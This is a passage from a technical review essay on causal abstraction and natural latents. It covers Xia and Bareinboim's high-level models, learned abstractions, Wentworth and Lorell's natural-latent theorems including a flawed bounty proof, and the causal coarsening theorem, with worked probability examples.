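Another theorem shows that, given the complete low-level model and a grouped value map, their algorithm builds a high-level model that agrees with the low-level one on every high-level question, whether about observations, interventions or what would have happened otherwise. This agreement doesn't narrow the gap between 0.8 and 0.1. The low-level counterpart of "what happens if T = 1?" is now the lottery, so the two levels agree on 0.45 by construction.

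Usually nobody has the complete low-level model. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, without it, researchers can answer a low-level question from data exactly when they can answer its high-level counterpart by applying ordinary causal inference to the enlarged graph and the summarised data. The extra connections can make some questions unanswerable. In a variation on the insurance example, researchers don't record each customer's company, but they do record the hospital, which depends on the company. The type of plan and the claim then share a hidden cause, so observations alone no longer determine the effect of a cheap plan.

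### Images with one bit of summary

Xia and Bareinboim tested the extra arrow on pictures of handwritten digits. Odd digits are red with probability 0.9, and even digits are blue with probability 0.9. Blue digits are light with probability 0.7, and red ones with probability 0.3. A label names the colour and is wrong with probability 0.1. The high-level model keeps the digit and the label but reduces the picture to one bit, light or dark. They asked how often the label would be "red" if someone made a picture of the digit 0 light.

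A light 0 is almost always blue, so the answer is about 0.14. A model with no arrow from the digit to the label has to give the same answer for every digit, and the overall rate for light pictures is 0.34. In ten trials, neural networks restricted to the original graph never learned the right answer, however much data they had. Networks with the additional arrow improved with more data and had smaller errors than networks trained on the full pictures.

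A second experiment generated pictures of coloured digits. Each digit has its own colour nine times out of ten, so most 0s are red and most 5s are cyan. A good causal model should produce mainly red 0s when asked for typical 0s, 0s of every colour when someone sets the digit to 0, and mostly cyan 0s when asked how pictures of 5s would have looked as 0s. An earlier method by Xia and Bareinboim worked for all three with a 16-dimensional summary of the picture but failed with a single bit. When they drew the missing details at random, as in a projected abstraction, one bit was enough. As they increased the summary from 1 to 256 bits, the earlier method's pictures gradually improved, while the new method's pictures looked equally good at every size.

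The second experiment provides only sample pictures as evidence, with no score for their quality. If a picture takes 100 bits and the summary keeps 10, the method makes up the other 90, just as a new coin toss replaces the lost private bit in the two-chunk example. The result is a plausible picture but not the original, so the experiment doesn't show that one bit can hold a picture.

### Acting on an average

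The average risk of 0.45 is useful for planning hospital beds for a population in which totals of 1 arise in the usual proportions, but much less useful to a doctor choosing a treatment. A patient with neither kind high has a risk of 0.3, so going by the average, raising the total to 1 would be harmful. In fact, raising H alone would lower the risk to 0.1, while raising L alone would increase it to 0.8. Both risks differ from the average by 0.35.

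Even the direction of the advice depends on the proportions. The average exceeds 0.3 only if more than two sevenths of the people with a total of 1 have high L, so high-level models fitted in two countries could lead to opposite advice, even though cholesterol works the same way in both.

Treatments can also change the proportions. Suppose a drug lowers L in patients who have both kinds high. They all end up with a total of 1 and a risk of 0.1, but the model still predicts 0.45. The weights of Beckers and colleagues are more helpful here because they describe how people carry out the intervention rather than how the total varies when nobody intervenes. Xia and Bareinboim accept that some applications may need a way of connecting the levels other than theirs. Someone choosing a treatment would also want to know the range of low-level effects behind the average, because 0.45 is a poor guide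 if one way of reaching the total gives a risk of 0.8 and the other gives 0.1.

### Learning abstractions from data

So far we have taken the summary as given, but it can also be learned. Zennaro and colleagues search for the maps between two causal models that give the smallest error, and they fit all the maps jointly because one map can affect several errors. In the cholesterol example, the map from L and H to the total is used for both the effect of diet on cholesterol and the effect of cholesterol on disease, so a map that gives a small error for the first can give a large error for the second.

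Much of the other work, including *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, uses only linear maps, which reduce the search to finding a table of coefficients. In *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks*, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2026) extend the problem from a pair of models to a network of them. The models' variables follow normal distributions, and the abstractions between models are linear and constructive. The learning problem splits into a separate one for each connected pair. In tests on synthetic data only, their method recovered a variety of network structures and performed competitively at learning the individual abstractions.

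Learning methods still need causal assumptions, since observations alone don't determine the effects of interventions. Xia and Bareinboim assume that somebody supplies the grouped graph and a list of the variables that violate the invariance condition. The list is needed because the graph alone can't identify those violations. It shows which variables are grouped, but not which of their values a modeller has merged. For example, diet → cholesterol → disease is the correct grouped graph whether the cholesterol variable is the total, the full pair or a constant.

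Definitions based on functions specify which values are merged, but they need a separate test of whether the merging is harmless. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes that the maps in Rischel's definition don't guarantee causal consistency on their own, because they only have to reach every high-level value. It therefore defines separate errors for different layers of questions, such as those about observations and those about interventions. A total-cholesterol model can reproduce every observed disease rate, which gives it zero error for observations, and still have a Jensen–Shannon error of at least 0.33 for interventions.

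## Natural latents and the natural-abstraction programme

A learning method can find a summary that passes some test, but another method, or another mind, might find a different one. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is about whether they would find the same one, and it combines two claims that can be true or false separately. The universality hypothesis is the empirical claim that a wide range of minds, including people and artificial neural networks, learn and use much the same abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is the mathematical claim that these abstractions are functions of information that a system contains many times over, so that anyone can recover it from many different parts of the system.

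Any small patch of a spinning gear, for example, reveals how fast the whole gear is turning, because the speed follows from the average motion of the patch's atoms and their distance from the axle. The exact velocity of a single atom can't be recovered from a distant patch. The hypothesis doesn't imply that every function of redundant information is a useful concept. The gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, so its speed squared times its temperature is redundant too, but there is no word for that quantity.

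As evidence for universality, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites the apparent representations of human concepts in neural networks, engineers' ability to merge separately trained networks, and how quickly babies learn words. Wentworth had earlier put the argument about word learning into numbers. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images. A rule for which images show an apple assigns yes or no to each one, so singling out one rule by brute force would take 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ bits. Toddlers learn the word from one to three examples, so they must have had the category almost ready before they heard it.

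The argument shows that labelled examples contribute very little to a toddler's concepts. It doesn't show how much of the rest comes from the world and how much from the toddler's brain. Toddlers all have similar brains, which could be why they form similar concepts. Evidence from neural networks is more informative but mixed, because separately trained networks share some features and not others.

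Minds might also agree on concepts that redundancy doesn't explain. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor are three objects, but observing any one of them isn't enough to infer the number three. Conversely, redundancy might identify the right quantities in physics, but minds with different needs might still use different functions of those quantities.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full time in this field. Besides natural latents, the review lists Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) among the attempts to explain how minds could translate between different collections of concepts.

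### What survives a long chain

Wentworth's first main result, the telephone theorem, concerns information that passes through many layers, like a whispered message in the children's game. Suppose a chunk of the world, X₀, is surrounded by nested Markov blankets X₁, X₂ and so on. These layers form a chain, so any information a distant layer carries about X₀ must have passed through every layer in between.

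Suppose each layer holds two bits. It passes one on unchanged and flips the other with probability 0.1. The table shows how much information each bit still carries about its original value.

| Steps from the start | Perfect bit (bits of information) | Noisy bit (bits of information) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.320 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0001 |

After twenty steps, the perfect bit is in effect the only information left. The theorem generalises this. The information I(X₀;Xₜ) can only fall as t grows, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. In a chain, the amount lost between layer t and a later layer t + k is

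I(X₀;Xₜ) − I(X₀;Xₜ₊ₖ) = I(X₀;Xₜ | Xₜ₊ₖ).

Once the left side is close to zero, so is the right side, so layer t adds almost no information about X₀ to what the later layer provides. The forecasts P(X₀ | Xₜ) and P(X₀ | Xₜ₊ₖ) therefore nearly agree. These forecasts are minimal sufficient statistics, so in the limit all the surviving information about X₀ is in a quantity that one can calculate almost exactly from any one of the distant layers.

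Wentworth summarises this by saying that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run. That is too strong if "perfectly conserved" means that each step passes it on without error. Suppose the noisy bit flips with probability 0.1 at the first step, with the probability halving at each later step. Every step loses some information, but about a third of a bit survives forever. The forecasts from successive layers get closer but never become equal.

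The theorem also does not limit how much information survives. A chain that copies everything satisfies the theorem, and the summary in that case is the whole of X₀. Wentworth has nevertheless cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries. That expectation may be right about the physical world, but it needs evidence beyond the theorem.

A more basic objection is that useful abstractions apply at finite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise has erased it in another galaxy. A theory about the infinite limit would discard the speed along with the jitter of the atoms. In the table, the noisy bit provides 0.32 bits of information to an observer two steps away, and the theorem does not determine the distance at which a modeller should drop it. Wentworth accepted this objection and said that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

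### Redundancy by resampling

The summary in the telephone theorem depends on the choice of blankets. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth looks for a summary that works for all of them. He starts with many variables and their joint distribution, picks one variable at random, replaces its value with a new one drawn given all the others, and repeats this many times. Any information about the original values that remains in the final ones must have been redundant, since the redrawing would otherwise have destroyed it. This procedure is called Gibbs sampling, and statisticians use it to draw random samples, but Wentworth studies the dependence on starting values that they want to disappear quickly.

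The simplest case is a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, redrawing either one from the other restores its original value. If the record is wrong 10 percent of the time, each redraw copies the other variable with a 10 percent chance of error. This is the same noisy chain as before, so the tenth redraw has only 0.008 bits of information about the original values.

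But exact redundancy is rare. In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, repeated redrawing eventually erases all information about the original values. In Wentworth's example, someone measures a stick n times, with a typical error of σ. Each redraw of the length, or of all the measurements, shifts their average by about σ/√n. With 10,000 measurements and an error of 1 millimetre, the average drifts by about 0.14 millimetres in a hundred rounds and by about 14 millimetres in a million. So the length is redundant if the number of variables goes to infinity before the number of rounds, but not in the reverse order. Wentworth chose to consider infinitely many variables and left the order of the limits for a mathematician to work out.

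His main claim about resampling is that variables far apart in a system with local interactions are independent given everything that resampling conserves. He argues that information can travel through many layers only if each layer contains enough to calculate it. Redrawing one layer leaves the information stored in the others, so resampling conserves it. The same summary would then work for every choice of blankets. In the gear, for example, the distant pieces of metal would be independent given the speed.

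Wentworth presents the proof as a sketch and expects it to contain subtle errors. He also writes that a claim about summaries "much lower-dimensional than the system itself" is now "basically proven", but he concedes in the same passage that he hasn't yet addressed the dimension, which leaves most of the claim unproven.

Local copies are also a problem. Suppose a system consists of many independent pairs of identical bits. Redrawing a single bit always restores its value, because the other bit in its pair determines it, so resampling one bit at a time conserves the entire state. Redrawing several variables at a time would erase the information in such pairs, but the theory doesn't determine how many variables to redraw.

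Wentworth also hoped to describe the details that remain once the summary is known. He had generalised an old theorem of Koopman, Pitman and Darmois. In a large, sparsely connected system, if a small statistic contains all the information about the parameters θ, then most of the distribution has the form

P(x | θ) ∝ exp(U(θ) · Σ gᵢ(x)),

where each gᵢ depends on only a few of the variables. This is an exponential family, like the normal distribution. If the same held given the redundant information, the details would be much easier to calculate. Wentworth thought in 2022 that he had a proof, but it was wrong, and he later put an 80 percent probability on the claim itself being false.

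### Minimal latents

In another approach, Wentworth began with a mind that models the world. A latent is a variable added to a model to explain the observed variables. In a Bayesian model of trees, the latent might consist of general facts about trees, and individual trees are independent given those facts. Many latents make the trees independent, including a complete list of the trees. A minimal latent does so while containing only information about the trees that every other such latent also contains. If a minimal latent exists, it is a natural variable for minds with different models to share.

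With two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, a minimal latent exists only if they are independent given their perfectly redundant information, which is the information that either variable alone determines exactly. X₁ is itself a latent that makes the two independent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ can't add any information about it. A minimal latent therefore can't contain any information that X₁ lacks. The same holds for X₂, so all the minimal latent's information must be perfectly redundant. The two signals in the earlier two-chunk example don't meet the condition, because one is a copy of the other with a 0.1 chance of error. They are dependent but have no perfectly redundant information.

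Trees also fail the condition, because two oaks resemble each other in ways that general facts about trees don't cover. Wentworth therefore relaxed it for systems with infinitely many variables. The relaxed condition requires any finite set of variables to be nearly independent, given the latent, of all but finitely many others. He argued informally that systems with local interactions have a minimal latent in this sense, but this relies on the infinite limit again.

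### Mediation and redundancy

Natural latents are Wentworth and Lorell's attempt at a version that works for finite systems and tolerates small errors. A latent Λ is natural over X₁ and X₂ if it satisfies both of these conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that the latent accounts for everything the two observables have in common. Redundancy means that each observable alone determines the latent. In the approximate version, the conditional mutual information I(X₁;X₂ | Λ) and the conditional entropies H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) only have to be small rather than zero.

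The two thermometers from the start, which sometimes read 10 degrees as 20 or 30 as 40, and vice versa, show that a variable can satisfy one condition without the other. The temperature satisfies mediation, because the readings are independent given the temperature. But it isn't redundant, since a single reading leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. "Hot or cold" is perfectly redundant, because either reading determines it, but it doesn't satisfy mediation, since the readings still have 0.32 bits of mutual information once it is known.

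Temperature does come close to being natural if we replace each thermometer with a set of five that err independently. One set then leaves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and chaotic motion makes the other details of separate chunks nearly independent.

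The central theorem about natural latents is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and each of them determines R, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Then R is a function of Λ. If it weren't, two values of R, say red and blue, would both be possible for the same value of Λ. Given that value of Λ, X₁ could take a value that implies red, and X₂ could take a value that implies blue. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, those two values could occur together, and R would be both red and blue, which is impossible. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* describes the mediator as containing essentially all the information the two parts share.

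A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, so a natural latent is unique except for how its values are labelled.

In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, one variable approximately determines another if the second has low entropy given the first. Someone who knows the first variable and always guesses the likeliest value of the second is wrong with a probability of at most half that entropy in bits.

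### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, almost all from cases where the bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

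For two observables, the theorem's error bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. So the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. They leave a tighter bound as an exercise, and it takes one line. If R is the median of the first batch, then

H(R | Λ) = H(R | Λ, X₂) ≤ H(R | X₂) = 0.058.

The equality holds because the second batch gives no further information about the first once the bias is known, and the inequality holds because extra information can't increase entropy on average. The true value, calculated directly, is about 0.041 bits, so the general bound is about three times too large here.

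The bound gets worse with more observables, because each one brings another approximate condition and Wentworth and Lorell's method adds up the conditions' errors. A single roll of a die also gives little information about the die's bias, so 1,000 separate rolls satisfy only a weaker kind of redundancy, in which any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other. Even then, no finite number of rolls determines the bias exactly, so the latent has to be a rounded version of it. Coarser rounding makes the latent easier to recover from each half but leaves more dependence between the halves.

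### Translating between two agents

Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Both latents satisfy mediation, and nothing else is known about Bob's. The theorem gives a precise condition for Alice to be certain that her latent is a function of his.

Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers exactly when hers is natural. If her latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. For the converse, the guarantee must hold for every latent Bob might use, including X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. So X₁ must determine Alice's latent. Bob could equally use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

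For example, if Alice explains the two single thermometers by the temperature, she has no guarantee that her concept carries over to Bob. He might use the first reading as his latent, and that reading is wrong one time in ten. But any mediator Bob uses determines whether the gas is hot or cold, so that part of Alice's concept always carries over.

*Minimal motivation of natural latents* extends the argument to more than two observables. A single observable may no longer be a mediator, but all but one of them taken together always form one. Translation therefore requires only that Alice's latent be a function of the remaining observables, whichever one is left out. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coin flips, and X₃ records whether they differ. Any two of these bits determine the third, so the full state meets this weaker condition, even though no single bit reveals anything about either of the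 other two. Every mediator determines the full state here, because the three bits are independent given the mediator but each is also a function of the other two, so all three must be fixed.

The translation theorem could also help a scientist who wants a concept to outlast the current theory. If a quantity is natural over two parts of the world, any later theory will determine it, provided the theory makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains how they are related. Wentworth and Lorell suggest using this to check work against paradigms that nobody can foresee.

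Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that minds will use natural latents when they exist, which the theorem doesn't establish. A system that predicts some observations from others and has little room to store information should favour the smallest mediator, while one that can't rely on any single input should favour information that many inputs share. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove the universality hypothesis.

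### When there is no natural latent

An exact natural latent exists only if some f₁(X₁) always equals some f₂(X₂) and the observables are independent given this common value. The most detailed common value, or largest redundant variable, can be found from a graph with a dot for each possible value of X₁ and of X₂, and a line between two dots if the values can occur together. Each connected group of dots is one value of this variable. The thermometers have two groups, hot and cold, but their readings are still dependent given the group, so no exact natural latent exists. If every pair of values is possible, all the dots are connected and only a constant is perfectly redundant.

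Approximate natural latents are more common than exact ones, but they often don't exist either. In the two-chunk example, neither a constant nor signal a is close to natural. A constant is redundant but leaves 0.531 bits of dependence between the chunks. Signal a leaves no dependence, but knowing B still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about a.

A variable can come closer to being a natural latent between two layers of a chain when the layers are farther apart. In the chain with a perfect bit and a noisy one, the perfect bit is redundant between any two layers. Conditioning on it leaves 0.32 bits of dependence between layers two steps apart, but only 0.008 bits between layers ten steps apart. The perfect bit therefore becomes an approximate natural latent at a finite distance, with a calculable error. This improves on the telephone theorem. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same pattern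 in any Markov chain whose state has a part that almost never changes and a part that soon becomes random.

Even when Alice has a natural latent, the guarantee assumes that she and Bob assign exactly the same joint distribution to the observables X₁ and X₂, which people with different experiences rarely do. They may disagree about everything else. Suppose X₁ and X₂ record the same coin flip, but Bob believes they record separate flips. He then needs no latent to explain them, and nobody can recover the result of the flip from an empty latent.

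They must also divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture two regions of space or two moments in time, divisions on which agents seem likely to agree, but a different choice of variables can create or remove redundancy. The result guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but computing it may not be feasible.

### Random latents and a failed proof

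Wentworth and Lorell used a looser definition of redundancy before 2025. Instead of requiring each observable to determine the latent, it requires each to reveal nearly everything that the pair reveals about it:

I(Λ;X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε.

They call latents of this kind stochastic, because the observables may leave them partly random, and call latents that meet the stricter condition deterministic. *$500 Bounty Problem* gives the example of a coin that is labelled with its exact bias and tossed in two batches of 200. Either batch gives a similar estimate of the label but doesn't determine it, so the label is a candidate for a stochastic natural latent. The label's first binary digit, which records whether the bias is above one half, is a candidate for a deterministic one.

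Both are rougher than they look. If all biases are equally likely, the first batch gives about 3.2 bits of information about the label, and the second adds 0.5. That 0.5 doesn't shrink with longer batches, because doubling the data always halves the variance of the estimate. The first digit does better on redundancy, since a batch leaves only about 0.09 bits of uncertainty about it. But it fails mediation badly. Knowing it still leaves more than 1.5 bits of dependence between the batches, because a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time behaves differently from one that lands heads 90 percent of the time.

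In the post that introduced *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell called their earlier paper mediocre, mainly because its stochastic latents gave less satisfying guarantees and added a confusing caveat to everything. With stochastic latents, one agent's latent was only a random function of the other's, and most theorems had to assume that the two agents' latents are related only through the environment. Deterministic latents don't need this assumption but are less general. Wentworth and Lorell therefore conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error, and they offered a $500 prize for a proof.

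In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell claimed the prize themselves with *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof relied on a result in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* about resampling the latent rather than the observables. A new latent, drawn from P(Λ | X₁), replaces Λ. Given X₁, the new latent is independent of X₂, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero. They argued that the other is at most nine times the original error.

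Within two months, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample with a ratio above ten, and they soon found others in which the ratio has no limit. The proof had replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with an approximation that holds only when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. It scaled all the errors down to meet this condition, but that shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

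A simple case shows how the bound can fail. A storm occurs with a tiny probability s, half of all storms cause a flood, and nothing else does. X₁ records whether there was a storm, X₂ records whether there was a flood, and Λ is a copy of X₂. The storm record leaves an average of s bits of uncertainty about Λ, and the flood record leaves none. Now redraw Λ using only the storm record, by tossing a coin whenever there was a storm. The new latent sometimes reads "flood" when there was a storm but no flood. To someone who knows only that there was no flood, that reading reveals a storm, which is extremely surprising. The resulting error is about

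(s/4)(log₂(1/s) + 1.44) bits.

For a storm with a probability of one in a trillion, this is about ten times the original error, and the ratio keeps growing as s shrinks. The original theorem assumed that every combination has nonzero probability, but giving the impossible ones tiny probabilities barely changes the result. The example refutes the resampling step but not the conjecture, because Λ is already a deterministic latent with a small error.

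Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged the mistake in the comments and at first thought it more than 80 percent likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory. Gillen and Harwood searched for counterexamples to the conjecture itself and found none. In their search, the deterministic error was always within a factor of two of the stochastic error. At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the resampling result for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 1 bit and so gives less weight to rare surprises. In that version, each error of the new latent is at most five times the sum of the original errors.

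This didn't fix the original proof of the conjecture. A later note on it states that Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the invalid step, and announces a new proof a year later. The error in the original resampling argument went unnoticed for several weeks after publication, so others need to check the new proof just as closely. The theorems of *Natural Latents* don't depend on the conjecture, because they assume deterministic redundancy, but how widely they apply to models whose latents are partly random does depend on it.

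A stronger conjecture was still open at the end of 2025. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* asks whether any two observables have an approximately redundant variable that contains nearly all the information about them that any other approximately redundant variable contains. The connected groups of dots settle the exact case. For the approximate case, a commenter proposed a counterexample built from many noisy pairs. Suppose X₁ consists of 100 independent fair bits, and X₂ is a copy in which each bit has a 0.1 chance of being wrong. If the permitted error is half a bit, any single bit of X₁ counts as redundant, since X₂ leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it. A variable that copies all 100 bits has an error of about 47 bits. The commenter did not rule out a variable that keeps only the information shared within each pair.

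## How the criteria compare

The joint distribution alone determines whether a latent is natural and whether a summary meets Wentworth's criterion, but it doesn't determine what causes what. In the two-chunk example, the signal b is a copy of the signal a with a 0.1 chance of error. The probabilities would be the same if b were the original coin flip and a the noisy copy. The signals are adequate summaries of their chunks either way, but setting a to 1 makes b equal 1 with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. So a high-level model with an arrow from a to b can satisfy the criterion and still be wrong about interventions.

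Reversing the arrow would correct that model, but sometimes no high-level model works. Suppose half of all patients with a disease have a severe form of it, and doctors give a drug to 80 percent of the severe cases and 20 percent of the mild ones. The survival rates are:

| | Mild cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Untreated | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Treated patients, who are mostly severe cases, have a survival rate of 50 percent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4). Untreated patients, who are mostly mild cases, have the same rate (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1). Treatment and survival are therefore independent. If severity counts as a nearby variable, the criterion averages over it, and the smallest adequate summary of the treatment is empty. But 65 percent of patients would survive if doctors treated everyone, and 35 percent if they treated nobody. Both interventions have the same empty summary,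 so no high-level model that uses it can predict both results.

### What changes without common causes

The drug example works because severity affects both treatment and survival. After an intervention on X, the hidden causes h keep their usual probabilities, so

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ P(Y | x, h) P(h).

Someone who only observes x should use P(h | x) instead of P(h). If no hidden cause affects both X and Y, the two calculations agree, so P(Y | do(x)) = P(Y | x).

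Suppose, then, that X causes Y without confounding, every value of X can occur, and f(X) meets the criterion. If f(x) = f(x′),

P(Y | do(x)) = P(Y | x) = P(Y | f(x)) = P(Y | x′) = P(Y | do(x′)).

So interventions that set X to values with the same summary have the same effect on Y. A high-level model that replaces X with f(X) and keeps Y is then an exact transformation for interventions that set X, Y or both. Every value of X must be able to occur because P(Y | x) is undefined when x has probability zero, so the criterion doesn't limit what happens if someone forces the system into such a state.

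Two inputs with the same summary can give the same outcome probabilities but different individual outcomes. Let Y be 1 if a bit X differs from an independent fair coin flip U, and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 half the time whichever value X takes, so Y is independent of X and an empty summary of X meets the independence criterion. But for either value of U, switching X changes Y, so the empty summary violates the abstract invariance condition even though there is no confounding.

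### From causal abstraction back to the criterion

An exact causal abstraction can fail the independence criterion. In the copied-bit example, chunk B's private bit s is a copy of chunk A's private bit r. A high-level model with only the signals is a constructive abstraction, since Beckers and Halpern allow the high-level model to drop some low-level variables. Neither r nor s affects the signals, so the two levels agree under every intervention. But the criterion has to account for s, so the signal a misses one bit of the information that chunk A has about chunk B.

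When variables share a common cause, a constructive abstraction may not even be closed. Suppose r records whether b will be copied wrongly from a, as a barometer records the air pressure that brings a storm. Changing r has no effect on b, so the model with only the signals is still a constructive abstraction. But seeing both a and r reveals b for certain, while seeing only a leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it.

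Independence given a summary follows from interventional consistency if X causes Y without confounding and the high-level model keeps all of Y. Then P(Y | x) = P(Y | do(x)), and consistency makes this equal to the high-level prediction for do(f(x)), which is the same for every x with the same summary. If the high-level model keeps only a summary g(Y), the same argument gives only closure, P(g(Y) | x) = P(g(Y) | f(x)).

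### The causal coarsening theorem

Confounding is common, so it is useful to know how often equal forecasts come with unequal effects. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) studied this for images that influence a behaviour T. Its observational partition groups images with the same P(T | image). Its causal partition groups images that give T the same probability when someone replaces the current image with one of them.

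In their main example, a hidden cause adds a vertical bar to the image and makes the behaviour more likely. A horizontal bar raises that likelihood directly. An observer needs to know about both bars to predict the behaviour, so the observational partition has four classes. The causal partition has only two classes, images with and without a horizontal bar, because drawing a vertical bar on the image doesn't affect the hidden cause.

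The causal partition here is a coarsening of the observational one: each causal class consists of whole observational classes. Chalupka and colleagues show that, in such cases, the smallest summary with P(T | image) = P(T | summary) consists of the causal class and a "spurious correlate", here the vertical bar. So Wentworth's criterion, applied to the image and the behaviour, would keep both bars, while someone who only wants to change the behaviour needs just one.

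The causal coarsening theorem states that, for almost all models with a given observational partition, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. "Almost all", or "generically", means that if each model is treated as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities, the exceptions have zero volume. They are like a line drawn on a square, which a randomly chosen point in the square has zero probability of landing on.

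In practice, the theorem reduces the number of experiments needed. If the coarsening holds, a researcher can sort the images by their forecasts and test just one image from each class. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) says the result proves that the causal grouping can almost always be learned from observational data. That is too strong, because the researcher still needs those experiments to find out which observational classes have the same effect.

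The theorem is false as Chalupka and colleagues first stated it, and the drug example shows why. Let m₁ and s₁ be the survival rates of treated mild and severe cases, and m₀ and s₀ those of untreated ones. With the same treatment policy, the forecasts are equal when

0.2m₁ + 0.8s₁ = 0.8m₀ + 0.2s₀,

whereas the effects are equal when

m₁ + s₁ = m₀ + s₀.

A model with equal forecasts must satisfy only the first equation. The second is an additional constraint, so almost all models with equal forecasts have unequal effects, which is the opposite of what the theorem states. Once the observational partition is fixed with both treatments in one class, the first equation holds for every model under consideration, but the proof treats it as a rare coincidence.

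Huang, Lu and Tolbert give a later version in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) and credit it to a 2017 paper by Chalupka and his co-authors. This version instead holds the causal partition fixed, along with a third partition that groups states by how likely they are under each value of the confounder. Two states with different effects then have equal forecasts only by coincidence, and the set of these coincidences does have zero volume. Huang and colleagues extend this version to continuous outcomes by sorting them into bins.

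The later version is true but gives limited reassurance. Under confounding, exactly equal forecasts are unlikely to arise by chance, even for states with equal effects, so they usually have a structural explanation. For instance, the position of the horizontal bar is unrelated to the hidden cause or the behaviour, so moving the bar changes neither the forecast nor the effect. Applying the theorem therefore requires assuming that equal forecasts come from structure rather than from influences that cancel out. Chalupka and colleagues note its close connection with the faithfulness assumption, which rules out such cancellations in causal graphs.

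Near-cancellations aren't especially rare, and we can't distinguish them from exact ones with a limited sample. If we draw the four survival rates in the drug example uniformly at random, treated and untreated survival differ by less than one percentage point about 2.3 percent of the time. In about half of those cases, the drug raises or lowers survival by more than ten points.

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* extends the approach to effects. It puts two outcomes in the same class if they are equally likely under every intervention, and claims that the classes are a minimal sufficient statistic. But the classes can be too fine for that. Suppose chunk B's private bit s is an independent coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. Outcomes that differ only in s have different probabilities, so they fall in different classes, even though s has nothing to do with chunk A. A minimal sufficient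 statistic would merge them, because their probabilities stay in the same ratio whatever happens to A.

### Natural latents are summaries that determine each other

Let S₁ be the minimal summary of X₁ for predicting X₂, which groups together values of X₁ that give the same conditional distribution for X₂, and let S₂ be the minimal summary of X₂ for predicting X₁. An exact natural latent over X₁ and X₂ exists if and only if S₁ and S₂ determine each other.

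Suppose first that S₁ and S₂ determine each other. X₁ determines S₁ by definition, and X₂ determines S₁ through S₂, so S₁ is redundant. The observables are also independent given S₁, because S₁ is an adequate summary of X₁. So S₁ is a natural latent.

Suppose that Λ is a natural latent. X₁ determines Λ, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ is an adequate summary of X₁ and therefore determines the minimal one, S₁. Conversely, because X₂ also determines Λ, two values of X₁ that imply different values of Λ give forecasts with no possible value of X₂ in common. These forecasts differ, so S₁ determines Λ. The same argument applies to S₂, so S₁ and S₂ both correspond one to one with Λ, and each determines the other.

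A natural latent is a minimal summary that works for both sides. In the two-chunk example, the minimal summaries are the signals a and b. Neither signal determines the other because of the 0.1 chance of error, so signal a fails the redundancy condition by 0.469 bits.

In general, S₁ is an approximate natural latent if H(S₁ | X₂) is small. But an approximate natural latent can also exist when H(S₁ | X₂) is large, because minimal summaries preserve even tiny differences in forecasts. Suppose the chance of error is 0.0001 when chunk A's private bit r is 0, and 0.0002 when r is 1. Signal a is then a natural latent with an error of about 0.002 bits. But the minimal summary of A must include r, and knowing chunk B leaves almost a full bit of uncertainty about r.

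### Two older measures of what variables share

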